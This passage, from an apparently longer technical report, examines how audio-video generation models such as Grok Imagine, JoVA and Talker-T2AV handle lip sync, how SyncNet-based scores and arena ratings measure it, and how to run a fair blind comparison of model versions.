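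The mouth penalty had a much larger effect. The mouth covers only about 2.3 percent of the frame in JoVA's material, so a model can draw it badly and still have a low overall loss. During training, a face detector finds the mouth, and the program marks the same area in the latents. It then calculates the flow-matching loss again for that area alone, multiplies it by a weight, $\lambda$, and adds the result to the ordinary losses for picture and sound. The weight is zero for clips without speech.

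| Weight on the mouth ($\lambda$) | Lip sync (SyncNet confidence) | Share of words misrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 17% |
| 2 | 6.53 | 18% |
| 5 | 6.70 | 19% |
| 8 | 6.65 | 18% |

Without the penalty, the lips barely follow the speech. LTX-2 scored 6.21 on the same test and Ovi scored 6.41, and neither is known to use a mouth penalty of this sort, so Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that explicit guidance for the mouth is necessary. JoVA's joint training was fairly short, at 100,000 steps of 32 examples each, or about one pass through its three million clips. The penalty may let a model learn in a short time what others learn from more data.

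JoVA's training data also helps explain its results. About a million of the clips show people speaking, and an automatic filter removed those with poor lip sync. Another 1.36 million train the model to edit videos, and the remaining 650,000 show general scenes with natural sounds. JoVA led its own test and scored 6.65 on Verse-Bench, just ahead of Ovi's 6.61. That gap is too small to mean much, especially without margins of error.

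### A planner with two decoders

Talker-T2AV separates determining what happens next from generating the video and audio for it. It is autoregressive, meaning it generates a clip in order, one short piece at a time, using the earlier pieces to produce the next.

It also avoids most of the timing problem by using a much simpler description of the video. A fixed program represents each frame's facial movement with 40 numbers, and a separate picture supplies the person's appearance. Another program represents the sound with 32 numbers for each moment. Both run at 25 steps per second, so each video step has one audio step covering the same 40 milliseconds.

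The model groups four of these steps into a piece of 160 milliseconds. For each piece, it adds the numeric summaries of sound and movement and feeds the result to a small language model, the planner. The planner combines this with the text and everything generated so far, and produces one list of numbers for the next piece. One small diffusion transformer uses that list to generate four steps of sound, and another uses it to generate four steps of facial movement. The two don't exchange information while they remove the noise. A piece is almost as long as a latent step with fourfold compression, but the facial decoder still produces a separate description for every frame, so it can represent a brief closure of the lips.

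Ye and colleagues trained Talker-T2AV on about a million talking-head clips, mixed with an equal share of speech without video. They compared it with five joint models on 200 English and 200 Chinese clips. In English, its SyncNet confidence, a lip sync score, was 6.33, compared with 4.67 for LTX-2, the next best model. A speech recogniser mistranscribed 5.5 percent of Talker-T2AV's English words and at least 25.7 percent of the words from each of the other models. In Chinese, Talker-T2AV's lip sync score was 5.47, and the next best was UniAVGen's 3.17.

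The comparison favours Talker-T2AV in two ways. It generates only talking heads, while four of the five other models are general video models. The other models also generate clips of a fixed length, so they must rush or cut a line that doesn't fit, while Talker-T2AV continues until the line is finished. Its variable clip length probably explains part of its lead in clarity.

Feeding the planner alternating items of sound and movement, with the sound first, scored 6.29, about as well as adding the two together. With the movement first, the score dropped to 4.63. Ye and colleagues think that speech sets the rhythm, and that the model learned its pronunciation largely from the recordings without video. This fits with Pham's group's finding that letting the sound clear up early helps.

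Talker-T2AV is also much faster than its rivals. On one Nvidia H20 processor, it generates 24 frames per second, almost as fast as the video plays. The rivals took between one and 21 minutes to generate each second of video.

This design is too simple to have made a clip like Musk's, because a code for facial movement can't represent a man picking up a dog, a moving camera or a second speaker walking in. Small errors also build up from piece to piece, so long speeches gradually get worse. Ye and colleagues don't claim that their approach would work for general scenes.

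The scores from the different groups are hard to combine:

| Model | Design | JoVA's own test | Verse-Bench | Talker-T2AV's English test | Talker-T2AV's Chinese test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoVA | One pool | 6.70 | 6.65 | – | – |
| Talker-T2AV | Planner and two decoders | – | – | 6.33 | 5.47 |
| UniAVC | Two linked networks | – | 6.72 | – | – |
| MiniMax-H3 | Unclear | – | 6.96 | – | – |
| Ovi | Two linked networks | 6.41 | 6.61 | 4.17 | 1.50 |
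| LTX-2 | Two linked networks | 6.21 | – | 4.67 | 1.66 |
| UniAVGen | Two linked networks | 5.87 | – | 2.56 | 3.17 |
| UniVerse-1 | Two linked networks | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.09 | 0.66 |

All the figures are SyncNet confidence scores. Ovi scores higher than LTX-2 on JoVA's test but lower on both of Talker-T2AV's tests, so the choice of clips can reverse a ranking. JoVA and Talker-T2AV each lead the tests their own developers put together, and no one has tested them against each other. Models with two linked networks also range from very poor to very good. You could therefore tell little about the quality of a company's lip sync from knowing which of these designs it uses.

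### What is public about xAI's own design

xAI's clearest statement on the subject is the line in its 1.5 release note about making effects, background sound and dialogue "in the same pass". Most readers will take this to mean joint generation of sound and picture. Strictly speaking, though, xAI only says that the three kinds of sound share a pass. A system that finished the picture first and then made the whole soundtrack in one go would fit the sentence too.

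Ethan He joined xAI in mid-2025 and helped build Grok Imagine 0.9 in three months. After leaving the company, he told Latent Space that 0.9 generated audio and video jointly. Versions 1.0 and 1.5 probably do too, because xAI would need a good reason to abandon that approach, but he didn't describe the design of either version.

He also believed that 0.9 was the first model of this kind in large-scale use, which is doubtful. Google released Veo 3, which Ye and colleagues list among the joint generators, about five months earlier, in May 2025.

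According to He, the hard part was aligning sound and picture in time. A written description usually matches a video only loosely and rarely specifies what happens at each second. Speech has to match the picture at every moment, so the model needs some way to represent time. When asked for the ideal length of a time step, he said only that it depends on the model's design. Earlier, when the hosts asked how the team had built its image model, he said, "I cannot comment specifically how xAI did", and used Cosmos as his example. His remarks on compression and denoising therefore describe common practice, and xAI's compressor may well work differently.

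Captioning the training videos was also difficult. Developers usually have a model write the captions, but most models that can describe a video can't understand its sound. According to He, audio captions took a lot of work from both people and machines, and they had to include the dialogue.

None of this shows whether Grok Imagine uses linked networks, a single pool of latents, a planner or something else. It is also unknown whether xAI adds a penalty for the mouth, or whether 1.5 Fast gets its speed from step distillation. He said production models generally run in only a few steps. If 1.5 Fast does too, its lip sync may be worse as a result, as it was in Lip Forcing's two-step copy.

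Better speech in 1.5 may not have required a new design. He told Latent Space that the biggest improvements in quality often came from fixing small bugs in the data and training code, and seldom from new algorithms. If the sound in some training clips runs two frames late, the model will learn to move its lips at the wrong time. Correcting or removing those clips could improve lip sync without changing the network.

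## How to test whether lip sync has improved

Musk and xAI gave no measurement of the improved speech, but anyone with access to an old and a new model can make one. Researchers mostly rely on SyncNet scores, which are easy to compute and repeatable but misleading in several common situations. A blind comparison by viewers is better evidence for a claim about what people see and hear.

### What "better lip sync" can mean

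A generated clip of someone speaking can go wrong in several ways. Suppose a user asks for a woman who says "Bring me the map" while a man beside her listens. The sound might run slightly ahead of the picture throughout, which an editor can fix by shifting the soundtrack. The timing might be right but the woman's lips might never close for the b, m and p sounds, which shifting the soundtrack won't fix. The man might mouth her line. Or every mouth shape might be correct while the rest of her face stays frozen, so the clip still looks fake.

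Time offset, mouth shape, choice of speaker and natural expression can each improve without the others. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (Quignon, Chopin and colleagues, 2025) compared real footage with videos from 17 programs that animate faces, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. OmniAvatar scored 0.997 for how well the opening of the mouth followed the loudness of the voice, but only 0.465 for the amount of lip movement, because it exaggerated lip movements. Hallo2 scored 0.988 for the amount of lip movement but 0.24 for head movement.

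The loudness score is crude. During a long "mmm" the voice is loud but the mouth is shut, so even real footage doesn't match perfectly. A score near 1 means only that the average mismatch is about as large as in real footage, and a program could achieve that while getting many mouth shapes wrong.

### How much delay viewers notice

The usual reference for time offsets is ITU's *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998), a recommendation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It draws on viewing tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia, which gave similar results. The frame counts here assume 24 frames per second:

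| Average viewer | Sound early (lips late) | Sound late (lips early) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to notice | 45 ms, or 1.1 frames | 125 ms, or 3.0 frames |
| Stops accepting it | 90 ms, or 2.2 frames | 185 ms, or 4.4 frames |

People are much more tolerant of late sound than of early sound, probably because they are used to hearing speech slightly late. The voice of someone ten metres away arrives about 29 milliseconds after the light does. The direction of an error therefore matters as much as its size. If a video model moves the lips three frames too late, the sound is 125 milliseconds early, well past the point that viewers accept. The average viewer only just notices when the lips move three frames too early.

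These thresholds are a rough guide to AI clips. The ITU's test conditions specify a newsreader on a television two metres away, not a phone in the hand. The tests also used real footage, with correct mouth shapes and a constant delay. A generated clip can be on time for one word and late for the next, which the thresholds don't cover. The film standard the ITU quotes is stricter, at half a frame either way.

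Playback adds its own delays. Wireless headphones can delay the sound by a tenth of a second or more, so a tester should measure sync in the file itself and have all the judges use wired headphones or the same speakers.

### How SyncNet measures a clip

Chung and Zisserman, in *Out of time*, introduced SyncNet as a tool for finding lip sync errors in television. It works on short samples of picture and sound:

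1. A face tracker finds the speaker's face, and the program cuts out the mouth in five consecutive frames. At 25 frames per second, they cover 0.2 seconds.
2. The program describes 0.2 seconds of sound with 13 numbers for each of 20 moments. The numbers summarise how strong the different pitches are.
3. One network converts the mouth images into a list of 256 numbers, and another converts the sound into a list of the same length. Researchers call these lists embeddings.
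4. The program calculates the distance between the two lists. A short distance means that the mouth and the sound probably belong together.
5. It repeats the calculation with sound from up to a second earlier and later, and averages the results over many samples from the clip.
6. The shift with the smallest average distance is the estimated offset. The gap between that smallest distance and the median distance, the middle value of them all, is the confidence.

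Training gives the distances their meaning. Chung and Zisserman used about 600 hours of BBC news from 2013 to 2015. A genuine pair was a mouth sample with its own sound, and a false pair was the same sample with sound from up to two seconds away. Both sounds came from the same clip, so the network couldn't succeed by learning which voice went with which face. Training reduced this loss:

$$E=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[y_n d_n^2+(1-y_n)\max(m-d_n,0)^2\Big]$$

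Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $d_n$ is the distance for pair $n$, and $y_n$ is 1 for a genuine pair and 0 for a false one. A genuine pair adds to the loss whenever its distance is above zero, while a false pair does so only if its distance is less than the margin $m$. The network therefore learns to put matching mouths and sounds close together and to keep the others at least $m$ apart.

Chung and Zisserman corrected clips and checked whether a person could still detect an error. One 0.2-second sample was enough to remove any detectable error in 81 percent of clips, and averaging over a whole clip raised this to more than 99 percent. They also reported very good results on Korean and Japanese videos, but gave no figures.

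Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*, turned SyncNet's output into two scores for generated video, LSE-D and LSE-C. The letters stand for "lip sync error", distance and confidence. If $D(k)$ is the average distance when the program shifts the sound by $k$ frames, then:

$$\text{offset}=\arg\min_k D(k)$$
$$\text{LSE-D}=\min_k D(k)$$
$$\text{LSE-C}=\operatorname{median}_k D(k)-\min_k D(k)$$

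Better lip sync means a lower LSE-D and a higher LSE-C, even though LSE-C has the word "error" in its name. The SyncNet confidence scores that developers of joint audio-video models publish are LSE-C. However, the names aren't completely standard. *A Bridge from Audio to Video* (2025) uses LSE-D for the distance between points on the lips in a generated video and in a real one.

The following distances are invented. They show three clips at 25 frames per second and only seven shifts, far fewer than a real search would use:

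| Delay added to the sound | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 frames | 11.8 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| −2 frames | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| −1 frame | 10.2 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| 0 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| +1 frame | 9.9 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| +2 frames | 11.4 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| +3 frames | 12.0 | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Estimated offset | 0 | +2 frames | 0 |
| LSE-D | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| LSE-C | 11.4 − 7.0 = 4.4 | 11.4 − 7.0 = 4.4 | 11.4 − 9.6 = 1.8 |

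Clip A is well synchronised. In clip C the timing is right but the mouth shapes are vague, so no shift gives a good match. In clip B the sound fits best when delayed by two frames, so it was 80 milliseconds early. The average viewer would notice that, but clip B has the same LSE-D and LSE-C as clip A because both scores use the best distance and ignore the shift at which it occurs.

### Where the scores mislead

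The problem with clip B also occurs in practice. *KeyFace* (2025) shifted the sound of synchronised clips by increasing amounts. Both SyncNet scores stayed flat up to a shift of about 400 milliseconds, more than twice the delay viewers accept. A company could therefore fix an annoying constant delay without improving its LSE-C. Testers should always report the offset alongside the two scores.

Turned heads can also distort the scores. The *KeyFace* tests found that rotating the picture by 20 degrees or more changed both scores greatly, although the timing was the same. Quignon and colleagues add that brightness, image quality and the exact crop around the mouth also affect the scores, so a new model that produces sharper faces could score higher without moving the lips any better. If a hand or a microphone hides the mouth, there may be nothing to score. Leaving out such clips favours a model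 that often hides the mouth, so the results should include the share of clips with a usable face.

When a scene has several people, the tester has to choose whose mouth to score. SyncNet can help, because the speaker's mouth should match the sound best. On recordings of a panel discussion, Chung and Zisserman scored at least 99.8 percent at finding the speaker when they averaged over 100 frames. With only ten frames, the scores for individual speakers ranged from 83 to 98 percent, so quick exchanges are harder. But if a video model gives a woman's line to a man, the clip will still get a high score because his mouth matches the sound, and only someone who knows the prompt can mark it as wrong.

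Songs are likely to score badly even when the lip sync is accurate. A singer may hold one vowel for a second or more while the mouth hardly moves, so many time shifts between the audio and video fit about equally well. The median distance is then close to the smallest, which lowers LSE-C. Instruments probably make the network less accurate too, since it was trained on news broadcasts.

A more serious problem is that developers can train a model to score well. Prajwal's group did this with Wav2Lip, which redraws the mouth in an existing video. They trained their own variant of SyncNet, froze it, and used it to penalise Wav2Lip for poor matches between lips and audio. They then scored the results with the original SyncNet. On two of three standard sets of clips, Wav2Lip scored better than real footage on both LSE-D and LSE-C. On one of them, its LSE-C, the confidence score, was 7.49, compared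 with 6.93 for the real videos.

People disagreed with that result. Fourteen judges rated the same programs on YouTube videos, on a scale up to 5. Real videos got at least 4.83 on every rating Prajwal's group reported, and no version of Wav2Lip got more than 4.24. Most judges also preferred a version of Wav2Lip with slightly worse sync scores but a better-looking face.

Lip sync systems now often score higher than real footage. In tests by Cho and colleagues, real videos had a SyncNet confidence of 7.95, and six of eleven systems scored higher, up to 8.98. A program can outscore real people without being more accurate, because people mumble, turn away and smile in the middle of a word, while a program can give every sound its most typical mouth shape. Cho and colleagues also used SyncNet confidence as a reward in training, as did Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Hallo-Live*, for a model that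 generates speech and picture together. It is unknown whether xAI does the same. If it does, a higher score for a new Grok Imagine model would be weak evidence that its lip sync has improved.

Quignon's group collected 3,519 choices from people who watched two videos with the same speech and picked the more realistic one. Across the 17 programs, the correlation with these choices was −0.16 for LSE-C and −0.27 for LSE-D, so neither score predicted what people liked. Wav2Lip had the best SyncNet scores but was among the programs people chose least. But the group asked about realism in general, and 17 programs is a small sample, so the plausible range for the LSE-C correlation was wide, from −0.61 to 0.39. The group's own lip sync score had a correlation of 0.40, which was not statistically significant either.

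Two smaller tests also suggest that automatic lip sync scores do not always match what viewers perceive. *VoiceCraft-Dub* (2025) asked five people to rate lip sync specifically, and their ratings correlated only weakly with LSE-D. *LipDiffuser* (2025) found consistent differences in SyncNet scores between two types of speech program, but attributed them to quirks of the network because viewers would probably not notice them.

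The scores are still useful for finding serious failures. In tests by Prajwal and colleagues, dubbed videos whose speech didn't match the lips had an LSE-C of 0.9, and judges rated their sync close to zero. Viewers would almost certainly notice a rise from 1 to 6, but they might not notice one from 6.5 to 7.

### What a current benchmark shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 prompts for videos with sound that people might actually want, such as adverts, film trailers and cooking lessons. About 44 percent of the prompts involve speech. The researchers ran the prompts through 12 systems and used SyncNet to measure the lip sync error in frames.

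A speech recogniser transcribed the soundtrack, and Google's Gemini model checked the transcript. The words had to match any dialogue given in the prompt. If the prompt only implied that somebody was talking, the speech had to make sense in the scene.

| System | Average lip sync error, in frames (lower is better) | Speech score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 | 2.00 | 86.7 |
| Kling 2.6 | 2.30 | 89.6 |
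| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.39 | 94.5 |
| MOVA, with first image by NanoBanana2 | 2.70 | 82.5 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 3.43 | 93.5 |
| Veo 3.1 Quality | 3.59 | 96.1 |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.32 | 89.3 |
| Sora 2 | 4.50 | 88.6 |
| LTX-2 | 4.76 | 87.1 |
| MOVA, with first image by Emu3.5 | 4.83 | 81.7 |
| Wan 2.2, with sound added afterwards | 5.38 | 53.4 |
| Ovi | 5.40 | 76.5 |

At SyncNet's usual 25 frames per second, the errors range from 80 to 216 milliseconds. The largest would be unacceptable whether the sound came early or late. An error of 80 milliseconds would be noticeable only if the sound came early, and the averages don't show whether it did. They may also combine many good clips with a few complete failures. If SyncNet finds no real match in a clip, its estimated offset is roughly random and can be very large.

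Clear speech doesn't always come with accurate lip sync. The Quality version of Veo 3.1, Google's video model, had the best speech of all, but its lip sync error was one and a half times that of the Fast version. This is a good reason to rate sound separately, since a viewer who hears clearer speech may easily conclude that the lip sync has improved too.

The change from LTX-2 to LTX-2.3 is an example of a documented improvement. The lip sync error of LTX-2.3 is less than half that of LTX-2, while the speech score is almost the same. An overall ranking would largely obscure this improvement, because lip sync makes up only a tenth of the benchmark's total score.

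In the two MOVA results, the same model animated both sets of images, but the error was almost twice as large with starting images from Emu3.5 as with those from NanoBanana2. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since Zhou and colleagues give no margins of error for lip sync. But a small, blurred or turned face in the starting image probably makes the mouth harder to animate, or harder for SyncNet to score. If a test compares two versions of Grok Imagine using different starting images, any difference in their scores could therefore come from the images instead of the models.

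Ten expert raters checked several of the benchmark's scores on 85 tasks. Their judgements correlated well with the speech score (0.83), but they didn't check the lip sync score. That score has all the usual weaknesses of SyncNet, except that it does reflect constant delays.

Other benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *AVBench* (2026) combines SyncNet-style confidence and time offset in a single lip sync score, so the invented clip B would lose points. *VABench* (2025) includes clips that start from a still image, the only kind the June preview of Grok Imagine 1.5 could make.

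### A fair comparison of an old and a new model

A small team could compare two versions of a video model in a few days. The most important rule is to decide, before generating any clips, which prompts and starting images to use, how many attempts to make, what to ask the judges and how to handle failures.

Twenty prompts with four takes each would give 80 clips per model and 80 pairs to judge. Both models should get the same wording, starting image, clip length and resolution. The spoken lines should contain plenty of b, m and p sounds and be short enough to fit comfortably in the clip. Most prompts should show one person facing the camera, with a few harder cases: a turned head, two people in conversation, a song, a pause in the middle of a sentence and at least one other language. The pause is useful because a poor model may keep the mouth moving when nobody is speaking. It should last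 at least 0.3 seconds, the minimum Quignon's group used for its test of silent lips.

The team should keep every take. If a model produces no speech or gives the line to the wrong person, the team counts the take as a loss or puts it in a separate category, whichever it chose before the test. Regenerating a bad take for only one model would invalidate the test, even if done in good faith.

The team pairs each take from the old model with the take of the same number from the new one. A program hides the model names and file names, shuffles the order of the pairs and puts the new model's clip on the left half the time. It also removes visible logos and sets all clips to the same loudness. Each judge then chooses the clip in which the mouth movements fit the speech better. If asked about realism instead, judges would also consider lighting, skin and hair. They should be allowed to answer "no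 difference", and they need to be fluent in the language of the clip.

The ITU recommends at least 15 judges with normal eyesight, including experts and ordinary viewers, and sessions of less than half an hour. These rules date from the time of tube cameras but are still sensible, since tired viewers start to miss small delays.

The judges should rate sound quality in a separate round, listening to each pair without the picture and choosing the clearer and more natural voice. If the new model wins clearly on sound but only narrowly on lip sync, "much better lip sync" would be a poor description of the upgrade. It would also help to record cases where the wrong character speaks, stiff expressions and constant delays separately, because an overall preference doesn't show which of them changed.

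Some pairs should test the judges. The team can take a well-synchronised real clip, make a copy with the sound 125 milliseconds early, and check that people prefer the original. A judge who fails this check adds only noise. Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, used the same idea to test automatic measures of general sound timing, adding known faults to real clips. When they shifted the sound step by step, the best measure ranked the results almost in the right order, scoring 0.84 out of 1. The other three scored between 0.16 and 0.39.

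### How certain 80 pairs can be

Suppose the new model wins 52 of the 80 pairs, or 65 percent. If the pairs are independent, the 95 percent interval is approximately:

$$0.65\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{80}}=0.65\pm0.105$$

This gives a range of roughly 55 to 75 percent. Since 50 percent would mean no preference, the result favours the new model, but the true advantage could be small or large.

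The pairs in this test are not independent, however, because each prompt supplies four of them. All four takes share a face, a line and a starting image. If the new model happens to be good at that face, it will probably win all four, and the last three wins will add little information. A common correction uses the number of takes per prompt, $m$, and the correlation between their results, $\rho$:

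$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With four takes and a correlation of 0.5, the 80 pairs count as only 80 / 2.5 = 32 independent ones. The interval widens to about 48 to 82 percent, so the same 52 wins no longer rule out that the models are equally good. Having several judges watch the same pair makes the verdict on that pair more reliable, but it doesn't solve this problem because it adds no new faces or sentences.

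The team can calculate the interval without guessing the correlation. A computer can draw 20 prompts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's four takes together, and calculate the share of wins. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Using more prompts with fewer takes each would usually make it narrower for the same cost, but several takes are still useful because they show how often a model fails on the same request.

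Small improvements take far more comparisons to detect. If people prefer the new model 55 percent of the time, a team needs about 380 independent pairs just for an even chance that the interval excludes 50 percent. Automatic measures also have trouble ranking similar systems. Sharma and Tapadiya used 45 clips to compare two similar versions of a program that adds sound to silent video. For three of their four measures, the order of the two versions was wrong or unclear in about a third of random redraws. If the new model's lip sync is "much better", 80 pairs should be plenty. If viewers preferred it 80 percent of the time, even 32 independent pairs would normally be enough to show it.

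### Tests of the April model, and what one clip can show

It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test of the April model. AVGen-Bench covers 12 systems, but Grok Imagine is not one of them. A tester would also have had trouble identifying the model, because xAI gave developers no new video model name that month. A before-and-after comparison needs clips made from the same prompts in March and late April. Without such clips, the best substitute is to compare the original developer model with 1.5, if xAI still offers the original and hasn't reused its name for a newer model.

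Musk's clip of 9 April can't replace such a test, because he presumably chose it and nobody outside the company knows from how many attempts. Suppose an old model gets the lips right in one attempt out of ten. In ten attempts, the chance of at least one good clip is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent. For a new model that is twice as reliable, the chance is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent. Both models will usually produce a clip worth posting, so the audience won't see the difference in reliability.

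One good clip shows that a result is possible, provided we know which model made it and that nobody repaired it afterwards. A single unedited close-up of "Bob bumped my mum's pram" in which the lips close on every b, m and p would disprove the claim that the model can't handle those sounds. It would not show whether the previous version could do the same, or how well the new one handles other faces and languages. Likewise, one bad clip shows only that the model can fail. Even a side-by-side comparison of an old and a new clip proves little unless the person posting it chose the prompt and the number of attempts in advance and shows every take.

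## Comparing Grok Imagine with rival video models

Grok Imagine has done well in public rankings of video models since it first entered them in January 2026, but none of those rankings measures lip sync on its own. Version 1.0 was among the best-liked and cheapest models at launch. By December 2026, version 1.5 had fallen behind several rivals, and Google's newest model was more popular and cheaper. The most useful independent evidence on speech is indirect. Viewers preferred version 1.5 to 1.0 when they could hear the clips, but hardly at all when they couldn't.

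### How an arena turns votes into ratings

An arena shows people two clips that different models made from the same prompt and asks which they prefer. On the website Arena, formerly LMArena, users write the prompts themselves. Arena's help page (2026) says users can add an image, may have to wait up to ten minutes, and must view both clips before voting. The clips usually last five to eight seconds. Users learn the models' names only after voting, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

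Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt has been able to vote on the results, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Previously, other members of a Discord chat group could vote too. The new rule should help voters judge speech, because the person who wrote the prompt knows which character was supposed to say the line.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, writes its own prompts and screens its evaluators. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current rules. Each clip must play for at least eight seconds before a vote counts. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards every vote from a session that fails these checks. For clips with sound, it asks evaluators to wear headphones and plays every clip at the same loudness, so a model can't win by being louder.

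Both organisations report Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted share of votes for A is:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

With a 52-point lead, the higher-rated model should win about 57 percent of the votes, because $1/(1 + 10^{-52/400}) \approx 0.574$.

Artificial Analysis calculates its ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best explains all the votes. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so each board needs an arbitrary fixed point, and ratings from different boards aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis also changed its own fixed point between August and October. Over that period, version 1.5's rating went from 1,111 to 1,067, while its lead over Kling 3.0, a Chinese rival, grew from 39 points to 67.

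### Placings of versions 1.0 and 1.5

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that version 1.0 ranked first at launch on Artificial Analysis for both text-to-video and image-to-video. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company publishes The Batch, has invested in Artificial Analysis. These rankings probably don't measure speech, because Artificial Analysis doesn't compare silent clips with ones that have sound, and one of the models that 1.0 beat was Kling 2.5 Turbo, which the article prices "without audio".

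Three days before Musk's talking clip of 9 April, Magic Hour's *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) listed Grok Imagine 1.0 as first on Arena and on Design Arena, a smaller site, and third on Artificial Analysis. Later rankings come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a newer edition of the image-to-video board.

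| Date in 2026 | Version | Board and task | Place | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.0 | Arena, text-to-video | 4th | 1,357 ± 12 |
| 6 March | 1.0 | Arena, text-to-video | 6th | 1,358 ± 9 |
| 6 March | 1.0 | Arena, image-to-video | 1st | 1,404 ± 6 |
| 6 April | 1.0 | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video, via Magic Hour | 3rd | 1,333 |
| 12 May | 1.0 | Arena, text-to-video | 8th | 1,357 ± 7 |
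| June | 1.0 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | 11th | 1,078 ± 9 |
| June | 1.0 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video without sound | 4th | 1,233 |
| August | 1.0 | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | 11th | 1,076 ± 6 |
| August | 1.5 | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | 4th | 1,111 ± 8 |
| Late October | 1.5 | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | 9th | 1,067 ± 17 |
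| 1 December | 1.0 | Arena, image-to-video | 15th | 1,410 |
| 1 December | 1.5 | Arena, image-to-video | 11th | 1,453 |
| 1 December | 1.5 | Arena, text-to-video | 5th | 1,487 |

Arena's text-to-video ratings are weak evidence that xAI did not greatly improve the developer model under its existing name in April. Between 6 March and 12 May, xAI's entry collected about 74,000 new votes, more than two thirds of its total, but its rating moved by only one point. A large improvement should have raised the rating. The evidence is weak because better lip sync alone might barely affect the votes, and the phone apps could have had a different model.

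Version 1.5's fifth place in December may not reflect the video model alone. The changelog's only entry for 1.5 on the text-to-video board, dated 5 September, calls it `grok-imagine-video-1.5-agent`, and the agent also relies on other models. Its 147-point lead over version 1.0 is therefore probably not a fair measure of how much the video model improved. In image-to-video, the lead was 43 points, which corresponds to an expected 56 percent of votes against 1.0.

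### Where the figures 1404, 1473 and 52 come from

Basenor reported in June that version 1.5 had entered Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking in first place, with a rating of 1404 ± 6, a gain of 52 points over version 1.0. Other reports gave version 1.5 a rating of 1473 on Arena and listed the 52-point gain as an Arena result instead.

The 1404 rating almost certainly belongs to version 1.0 on Arena. Arena ranked xAI first at 1404, with the same 6-point margin, on 6 March, nearly three months before 1.5 appeared. In April, Magic Hour also reported a rating of 1404 for 1.0 on Arena, compared with 1333 on Artificial Analysis. Even in August, the best image-to-video model on Artificial Analysis was rated only 1365.

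The 52-point gain fits Arena best, though this is less certain. If version 1.5 started at 1473, version 1.0 was then at about 1421, a little above its March and December ratings. The two versions were 43 points apart on Arena in December. On Artificial Analysis in August, they were 35 points apart on the board with sound and 3 apart on the board without. New models' ratings often move by ten or twenty points as votes come in, so an early gap of 52 is plausible on Arena but less so on either Artificial Analysis board.

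### How much of a rating comes from speech

Arena's voters can hear sound if the model produces it, but not all models do. A vote can therefore compare a talking clip with a silent one, and a model may win points simply because its clip includes speech. Arena has separate video boards for text-to-video, image-to-video and editing, but it doesn't rate speech separately.

Artificial Analysis publishes separate ratings for clips with and without sound. These show a large difference between Grok Imagine and its rivals in August:

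| Image-to-video model | Rating with sound | Rating without sound |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0, from ByteDance | 1,191 | 1,337 |
| MiniMax H3 | 1,184 | 1,346 |
| Gemini Omni Flash, from Google | 1,182 | 1,365 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | 1,111 | 1,328 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1,076 | 1,325 |

Without sound, 1.0 was only 12 points behind Seedance 2.0, close to an even contest. With sound, it was 115 points behind, so about two thirds of voters should prefer Seedance. Version 1.5 cut that gap to 80 points but had almost no advantage over 1.0 in silent clips. The improvement voters noticed in 1.5 seems to have come mostly from its sound, which was still its main weakness relative to the leaders.

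This supports xAI's claim of better audio in 1.5, but only partly supports its claim of better lip sync. Better lip sync would raise only the rating with sound, but so would a more natural voice, better music or better-timed sound effects. The two boards also collect votes separately, so different prompts or voters could explain some of the pattern. The 35-point gain itself is fairly reliable. Given the published margins of error, it implies that 54 to 56 percent of voters would choose 1.5.

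A model can make a big improvement in lip sync without moving far up an overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' current prompts cover ten abilities in equal shares, and "Dialogue & Lip Sync" is one of them. Suppose a new model wins 80 percent of the votes on those prompts and exactly half of the rest. Its overall share is then:

$$0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.5=0.53$$

That is a lead of about 21 points, small enough to fall within the uncertainty on the October board. The real effect could be larger, because some of the other prompts also contain speech. Conversely, a model with beautiful lighting and convincing movement can rank first even if its lip movements often lag behind the audio.

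Existing tests suggest that both things happen. AVGen-Bench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, measured lip sync errors for several models that Artificial Analysis also ranked for text-to-video with sound in June:

| Model | Lip sync error in frames (lower is better) | Rating with sound |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 | 2.00 | 958 to 976 |
| Kling 2.6 | 2.30 | 982 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.39 | 1,089 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 3.43 | 1,000 |
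| Veo 3.1 | 3.59 | 1,094 |
| Wan 2.6 | 4.32 | 1,029 |
| Sora 2 | 4.50 | 1,080 |
| LTX-2 | 4.76 | 904 to 929 |

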